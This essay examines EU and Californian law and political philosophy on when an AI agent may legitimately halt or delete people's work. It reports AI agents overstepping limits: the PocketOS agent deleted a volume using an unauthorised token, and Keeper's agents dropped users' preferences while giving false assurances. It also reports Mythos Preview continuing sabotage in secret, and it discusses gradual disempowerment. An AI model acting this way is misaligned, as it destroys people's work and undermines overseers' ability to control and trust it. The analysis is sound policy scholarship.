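In the United States, a software provider's obligations to a user depend mostly on their contract, since no general federal law requires the provider to explain a suspension. EU law gives users more protection through three separate sets of rules.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to companies that store or transmit other people's content. If a hosting service removes a user's content or suspends the account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms, Article 17 requires the service to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must arrive by the time the restriction takes effect. It must include the facts, the law or contract term the service relied on, whether the service used automated means, and how the user can challenge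 the decision.

Article 20 also gives users the right to complain free of charge for at least six months. If a complaint shows that the provider's decision was wrong, the provider must reverse it without undue delay. An AI system can make the original decision alone, but the provider may not decide the complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome.

These duties concern the enforcement of rules about content. If a coding agent deletes the wrong folder while doing what its user asked, nobody is enforcing such a rule, so the user has no right to a statement of reasons. It is also unsettled whether an AI assistant is a hosting service, though a company that stores code for its customers more clearly is one.

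A second law, the platform-to-business regulation of 2019, protects firms that reach consumers through an online marketplace or app store. The platform must give a firm reasons before or when it suspends it, and must normally give 30 days' notice before ending its service altogether. It can skip the notice period if, for instance, the firm has repeatedly broken the terms. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025, so a firm that wants to rely on it should check which parts still apply.

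Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can usually demand that a human reconsider the decision.

A Dutch court has applied this article to suspended accounts. Uber had locked several drivers out of its app on suspicion of fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that their review was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. A provider therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every flag. But the drivers had lost their income, and a programmer locked out of a hobby project for an afternoon would have trouble showing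 a comparable effect.

| Duty | Which services? | Which users? | Does it cover a coding tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA: give reasons | All hosting services, whatever their size | People and firms in the EU | Yes, if it hosts the code; probably not an agent on the user's own machine |
| DSA: handle complaints | Hosts that spread content to the public, except small companies | People and firms in the EU | Probably only for public code |
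| Platform-to-business rules | Marketplaces, app stores and similar services | EU firms that sell to consumers there | Rarely, unless it also runs a shop for apps |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any organisation subject to the GDPR | Individuals, not companies | Yes, if a suspension seriously affects a person |

### What must people be able to do to the AI?

The most detailed answer is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. A company that makes a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, spot signs of malfunction, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Halting in a safe state matters for jobs like the retailer's, which can leave data inconsistent if they stop midway. The organisation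 that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

But Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These include AI that companies use to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent is not on the list. An agent that manages critical digital infrastructure could count as high-risk if it works as a safety component, although the Act's preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. The law might therefore require a stop button for an agent that halts a network to keep it from failing, but not for one that halts it to keep out hackers.

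Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027, for the uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on emergency AI shutoffs on September 18, 2026. The order, which many people call the kill switch order, does not require anyone to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down. Under the new order, two state agencies had until November 16 to recommend changes to state law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)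 reports that the recommendations were to include ways to require a shutoff and to widen the range of incidents that companies must report. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists the four outside experts Newsom appointed to advise on the work.

The agencies published their recommendations on time. The recommendations would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. State officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

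Officials could issue such an order only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court.

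California does not yet have the power to stop an AI model that threatens a catastrophe. In late November, Governor Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation to grant that power and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The legislature returns on December 7. Even if it passes the bill, the state would not be able to stop an agent that deletes one company's code.

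### The deleted repository

Suppose a ten-person firm in Lyon makes software for dental practices. It keeps its code in a private repository (a project folder with version control) at a large American hosting company with servers near London. The host uses an AI agent to look for malware. At 10 a.m. on Monday, the agent suspends the repository because one folder contains malicious files. The firm had collected them to test its upload filter. At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, the agent deletes the repository and its backups. The engineers have older copies on their laptops, but they have lost three weeks of work, which will cost €40,000 to redo.

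Hacking law is unlikely to help the firm. The host intended its agent to delete malware, so intention is less of an obstacle than at PocketOS. But under the UK Act, the host is responsible for its own servers and can normally decide what happens on them. In the United States, it would rely on the permission in its terms of service. The firm's position improves if those terms promise 30 days to restore suspended code, because by the reasoning in the Thomas case, a general right to delete malware would not cover this deletion. A prosecutor would still have to prove that someone at the host meant to delete the code without permission, and the host will say that its agent got the timing wrong.

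The DSA gives the firm more protection. The host had to send a statement of reasons by Monday at ten, naming the folder and the term it relied on and disclosing that software had made the decision. Citing only a "policy violation" would not be enough. Deletion is a further restriction and needs its own statement of reasons. The DSA also requires providers to enforce their terms in a diligent and proportionate way. The host could defend the suspension as proportionate, but it would struggle to defend the deletion, because the suspension had already stopped anyone from downloading the files.

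Because the repository is private, the firm probably has no right to a complaint procedure with human review. If the code had been public, the firm would have had six months to complain, but the host would have had nothing left to restore by Tuesday morning. The platform-to-business rules don't apply because the firm doesn't sell to consumers through the host. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't protect companies, though it might protect a freelance programmer who lost access to all her work in the same way.

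The firm may itself have to report the deletion to the French data protection authority. If the repository contained patients' details and the firm has no other copy, losing them could be a personal data breach, which the firm would have to report within 72 hours unless the breach was unlikely to put the patients at risk.

Neither Article 14 nor the California order would have required that a person be able to stop the agent on Monday. A malware scanner is not on the EU's list of high-risk systems, and Article 14 doesn't apply until December 2027.

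That leaves a claim for breach of contract. If the firm pays €2,400 a year and the terms limit liability to a year's fees, it would recover 6% of its loss. A French court might disregard the limit if it found gross negligence, and the firm could reasonably argue that deleting the backups after one day without any human review meets that standard. But the terms may require the dispute to be heard in California, where a French firm could spend more than €40,000 on lawyers. The firm's best chance was on Monday, when it could still have asked the host in writing to preserve the code and have a person look at the folder.

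## What would make the power legitimate?

An engineer can be certain that a program is harmful and still have no right to delete it. Contracts and statutes determine who may act in a given case, but a contract can give a company powers that its customers would be foolish to accept. Philosophers have long studied how having the authority to act differs from being correct, mostly in the context of governments and courts. The work of Joseph Raz, Philip Pettit and Seth Lazar also applies to an AI agent that stops or deletes other people's code.

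### Raz: does following it help?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, quotes the three theses that make up Raz's answer. An authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people it addresses. Someone normally has authority over a person who "is likely better to comply with the reasons which apply to him" by accepting the orders as binding than by working things out alone. An authority's order replaces some of that person's own reasons, whereas a request only adds one more to weigh.

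Hershovitz illustrates this with a doctor. A patient who knows no medicine will choose better drugs by following the doctor's orders, so the doctor has authority over him in that matter. The doctor may have no authority over a patient who is also a doctor, unless worry about his own illness clouds that patient's judgement. An authority can also help people without knowing more than they do. Drivers, for example, need somebody to settle which side of the road to use, though it hardly matters which side.

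Google's shared repository is a little like the road. Every programmer wants the code to work, and they all do better under one rule for undoing changes than by arguing over each failure. At the retailer, the agent has a weaker claim to authority over the colleague, because she knows why her job is blanking names. But she can't use that knowledge while she is asleep, so she might sensibly accept a rule that lets the agent halt her job at night. She can decide in the morning whether to delete the code, and will probably decide better than the agent. Raz's account therefore supports many halts but few deletions. It also rules out halts that serve only somebody else's interests, such as stopping a customer's research because it competes with the provider's.

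Raz's account doesn't fit software perfectly, because an agent that deletes a file gives nobody an order to follow. Hershovitz points out that a person who gets his way by blackmail has power but not authority. A deletion is similar, because it takes effect whether or not the owner accepts it. It makes more sense to apply Raz's question to the rule the agent enforces and ask whether the people under that rule would do better by accepting it.

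Hershovitz objects that Raz judges an authority only by what it decides, so a wise dictator might pass his test, when how it decides also matters. Citizens object when a government makes even a good decision in secret, whereas patients don't care whether their doctor read the research or asked a specialist, as long as they get the best available treatment. The cases differ because citizens are one another's equals, and because experts are harder to identify in moral and political questions than in medicine. *The Limits of Razian Authority* considers Hershovitz's criticism stronger than the charge that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may order. Raz discusses a related objection, that legitimate political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, and considers whether consent or membership of a community could create one.

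An agent's decisions resemble the doctor's in some respects and the government's in others. Whether a job is blanking 3,000 rows a minute is a technical question that a program can answer well. But skill with databases gives the agent no special standing to decide whether the names in those rows matter more than the colleague's program, which is a question about priorities.

### Pettit: power without a check

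Pettit's best-known example is a kind master who lets a slave do whatever he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but Pettit considers him dominated and unfree because he needs the master's permission to act. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) traces how Pettit refined the idea. He first counted interference as dominating only if it was arbitrary, and later only if the person affected did not control it. In both versions, having the power to interfere in this way is enough for domination, even if its holder is unlikely to use it and never does.

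Some interference is harmless on this account. Simpson describes a man who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet, making her promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When she refuses him the key at midnight, she restricts his choice on terms he set. If she kept it out of irritation, or even concern for his health, she would dominate him.

For agents, this shifts attention from what they do to what they could do. The agent at PocketOS had power over the production database as soon as it could read the token, and would have had the same power if it had never used it. Training a model to be careful, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, produces at best a kind master, because the check lies inside the model. Pettit writes that "freedom requires independency of the will of others, even the goodwill of others". A token that can't delete anything and a backup that the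 agent can't reach are both external checks. An agent that halts on a trigger the colleague has agreed to resembles the friend with the key. Whether a model has a will is debatable, but the company that directs it has one and can use the same access.

Simpson argues that nobody could have the freedom Pettit describes. Suppose a slave has three kind masters, each too weak to interfere with him alone. He is safe only while no two of them change their minds, so by Pettit's reasoning he is still dominated. Anyone strong enough to protect him could also join with others against him. Similarly, if a company requires two people to approve a permanent deletion, those two could agree to ruin a third person's work. Requiring three or four approvals makes this less likely but not impossible.

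Pettit could reply that domination requires a single will. Simpson discusses a test from the philosopher Niko Kolodny that would support this reply. The test is whether one person could still interfere if everyone else's intentions stayed fixed. Simpson rejects the reply as a defence of Pettit, but the test is a good one for engineers, who can check whether an agent could erase a file if everyone else went on doing what they are doing now. The agent at PocketOS could, but an agent can't where the system requires two people's signatures.

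### Lazar: who decides, and can they explain it?

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) is as suspicious of power as Pettit, but thinks that removing every chance of interference is neither possible nor desirable. He wants to reduce the risk of wrongful interference instead. He defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's options when they can't do the same in return. Software concentrates such power. For example, some US courts use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when deciding whether to detain people before trial. The head of the company that makes it could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by choosing a different definition of fairness.

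Lazar asks what people use a power for, how they use it, and what right they have to use it. A good aim answers only the first question. To use power in the right way, its holders must use no more than their aim requires, follow rules that people know in advance, and treat like cases alike. They must also let people see and answer the evidence against them, and somebody must be able to hold the power's holders to account. On the third question, Lazar thinks that anyone who governs others in high-stakes matters needs democratic authorisation from the people they govern, who can withdraw it. By governing he means setting, applying and enforcing the norms by which an institution works.

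People can't judge any of this unless they can find out what is happening. Lazar imagines a town whose computer picks 100 residents at random to fine people for dropping litter, tells only those residents, and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick something up, the passer-by can't tell the resident from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the resident any authority. An agent is in much the same position if its right to halt jobs appears only in a provider's internal settings.

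Lazar thinks an explanation should let a reasonably competent citizen find out which rule the system applied, on what evidence, who authorised it, and whether a small change in the data would have altered the result. It need not describe the model's inner workings. In Australia, an automated system called Robodebt sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits. A class action revealed that it had estimated their debts by averaging their income, a method it should not have used. The government owed that explanation to the public as well as to the people who received the notices, because it had acted in the public's name.

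The retailer's agent could meet much of this duty for a halt by sending a message that gives the trigger and the number of rows. A permanent deletion has to wait until the owner has had a chance to answer, since the code may be the only evidence that the agent was wrong. Lazar's standards also rise with the stakes. A small firm doesn't need a vote before it lets an agent stop jobs on its own computers, but a provider whose rules can stop work at thousands of companies comes closer to governing, though its customers never chose it for that role. Lazar sees this already in copyright, where governments left enforcement to online platforms. The platforms in effect rewrite the law by blocking too much to protect themselves from liability.

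Critics reply that accuracy matters more than explanation, because most patients would take a drug that works better over one that doctors understand better. Lazar answers that medicine has unusual advantages, since trials can measure whether the drug works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. Google's automatic rollback shares some of these advantages. Engineers can check afterwards whether a reversed change was at fault, and they work for the same company as the programmers whose changes are reversed. Customers affected by the hidden limits on Fable 5 had no way to measure the errors, and some competed with Anthropic. The critics' argument is therefore convincing for the rollback but weak for the limits.

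Critics also say that people seldom know why they decided something and make up a reason afterwards. Lazar replies that an explanation can describe the procedure and the evidence without relying on anyone's account of their motives. This kind of explanation suits AI agents well. For example, the record of which token the PocketOS agent used is more informative than the agent's confession.

### A test with five conditions

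These arguments suggest five conditions for letting an AI system halt or delete someone's work:

- An accountable person or body has granted it the power.
- That person or body has announced the limits of the power.
- The act stays within those limits, preferably because something outside the model keeps it there.
- The affected person hears of the act and can contest it while a correction is still possible.
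- Somebody can withdraw the grant in practice as well as on paper.

The first two conditions come mainly from Lazar, whose litter wardens fail both. Pettit's demand for outside control shapes the other three. Raz's question applies earlier, when a company decides whether to grant the power at all. If the agent would judge worse than the owners, granting it is foolish, even if the company then meets all five conditions. An act can meet all five and still be a mistake, as when Google's software correctly applies its rule and reverses a harmless change.

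A customer's click on "I agree" is weak evidence that they legitimately gave a company power over their files. Hershovitz agrees with Raz that consent to a government is effective only if the government also passes an independent test. If that is right, it is hard to see why terms the customer never read should give the company unlimited power over those files.

| | Who granted the power? | Were the limits announced? | Did the act stay within them? | Could the affected person find out and object? | Could anyone withdraw the power? |
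|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRevert, as designed | Google's engineers | Yes, as a published rule | Yes, even when it blames a harmless change | Yes, the author can resubmit | Yes, its engineers can; some teams opted out of earlier versions |
| PocketOS | Nobody; the token was for web domains | No | There was no grant to stay within | Only after the volume was gone | Yes, by cancelling the token, but not within nine seconds |
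| Fable 5 limits | Anthropic | Only in a long system card | Outsiders could not check | No | Anthropic could; its customers could not |
| Keeper | Nobody; the lead had said to keep the preferences | No | There was no grant to stay within | In part, amid false assurances | Yes, once Keeper knew |

None of the four cases was a loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*'s sense, because people could still stop or correct each system. PocketOS and Keeper might both count under the much broader wording of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because the agents in those cases went beyond what people had asked. The Fable limits fit none of the definitions well, because the system did what its developer intended.

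The deletion at PocketOS was unauthorised, but Crane could have switched the agent off at any time. Such an act can still be a warning sign of loss of control. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) treat Mythos Preview shutting down too many evaluation jobs as a sign of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues a goal in situations where its makers did not intend it to. They add that control can fail even when there is no strong evidence of a hidden goal.

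The Fable limits are the reverse case. Anthropic authorised and fully controlled them, but the people whose answers they weakened could neither see nor correct the limits. An operator can also lose oversight of a system it has authorised if nobody reads the system's log, even if the log is perfect. Verma and Tkeshelashvili recommend repeated authorisation along with live monitoring. An agent's power would then end unless someone renewed it, and having to renew it would give that person a reason to read the log.

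### When nobody can take the power back

If an agent may disable any account that shows signs of a break-in, a false alarm could lock out the engineer who is trying to shut it down. The agent would have stayed within its announced limits, but nobody could withdraw its authority in time. No operator can legitimately grant such a power, because using it would defeat the fifth condition. The problem gets worse in larger systems. An agent that guards a country's payment network and can lock out its own supervisors might do enormous damage before anyone regained access.

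Such a lockout would be a mistake, but a model might also resist on purpose, and the evidence on this is mixed. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that the UK AI Security Institute didn't see Mythos Preview sabotage research tasks unprompted. When testers placed it partway through sabotage, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors, mostly in secret. This suggests that supervisors could miss sabotage already under way, but it doesn't show that the model would start any, because the testers had supplied the first steps.

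People can also lose the power to withdraw a grant because they have come to depend on the system, even if nothing locks them out. Suppose that after three years, nobody at the retailer can run the night's work without the agent, and rebuilding the old procedures would take six weeks. If each hour of disruption costs $2,000, switching the agent off would cost about $2 million. The managers would still have the right to do so, but at $200 per false halt, the company would save money by tolerating up to about 10,000 of them instead.

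### The gradual route

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could lose control this way without any AI system seizing power. They write that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

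If AI does most work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on strict human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Workers then earn less and have less influence as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies that gain can spend money to shape laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect their economic position through politics. The economy might grow throughout, and people might live comfortably while losing political and economic influence. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this process.

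*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models the same drift for one person and an AI that can only give advice. In the model, the advice can change how much of the person's behaviour follows it, so being free to ignore the advice does not guarantee the person's safety. An adviser rewarded for approval in each round may do best by first making the person more reliant on it. In one worked example, the best strategy never does this in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. A limit on influence certified only at launch doesn't account for how long the sessions will be. An outside cap on influence limits the harm, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to increase reliance, but neither restores what the person has already lost. This is a mathematical result about an ideal adviser, so it shows that the mechanism is possible,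 not that today's assistants work this way.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions, which users apparently followed word for word, and users treating the AI as an authority. Among conversations on which users had given feedback, the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, though the reasons are uncertain. People who give feedback may not be typical users. The analysis also concerns individuals, so it provides little evidence on whether companies or governments are losing control.

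In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues, he writes, describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, form coalitions and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Jedlička is not altogether reassured by this, because he expects that anticipation of very powerful AI could alone cause a social rupture before the technology arrives.

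Kulveit and colleagues foresaw part of this objection and replied that people might notice and still fail to coordinate, because economic pressure also weakens the political means of resisting it. The events of 2026 have so far supported Jedlička's view. Researchers' complaints made Anthropic reveal its hidden limits within days, and California's government drafted a law to shut down dangerous models.

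But people resisted what they could see: the researchers could object because Anthropic had announced its policy, whereas Keeper went about a month without noticing that its agents had dropped members' preferences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control may escape notice until people have already given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and for ways to detect it early. Figures on the US economy can't be relied on for early detection. Labour's share had stayed near 60% for over a century, which suggests the process had not got far when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, but wages might fall only after companies had handed over many decisions. The gradual route is therefore plausible but has little direct evidence behind it, and nobody yet has a good way to measure how far it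 has gone.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 leaders of several AI companies argued in public about handing decisions to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for "all agency and control and voice in the future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026) dates the remark to November 16 and adds that Altman rejected a life like a Labrador's, pampered by machines but with no control over its future. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

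The news site Axios then reported that some people at Anthropic believe sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions that humans now make. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on November 25 that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

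Some of Amodei's earlier remarks had gone further. According to The Straits Times, he forecast in late 2024 that AIs "will be the leaders" and will give orders to people and to one another. In February 2026 he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives and safety are at stake. The first remark was a prediction, not a recommendation, and the second concerned particular kinds of case. Castro reports that Amodei now distinguishes governing society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating that AI "should be just a tool" without building anything different. He has a point, since OpenAI also sells agents that do more and more work without supervision. Altman and Amodei both say that people must stay in control, so they disagree less about the principle than their quarrel suggests.

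Amodei's distinction works for the cancer drug but not for an agent that stops other people's computing jobs. The agent is completing a task for the operator, but in Lazar's sense it is also governing the colleagues whose jobs it stops, because it enforces a norm on people who never gave it the task. Keeping AI out of government would therefore leave much of this power untouched in companies where no one votes on the rules.

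Amodei did accept that AI may need limits when it builds its own successors. He doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to do this entirely by itself, but he did not say what the limits should be. Anthropic says in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that each version speeds up work on the next. That figure doesn't measure who decides what to build. People can keep making those decisions while AI writes nearly all the code, but only if they understand what they are approving. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They might then still have the right to withdraw an AI system's authority without being able to tell when they should.
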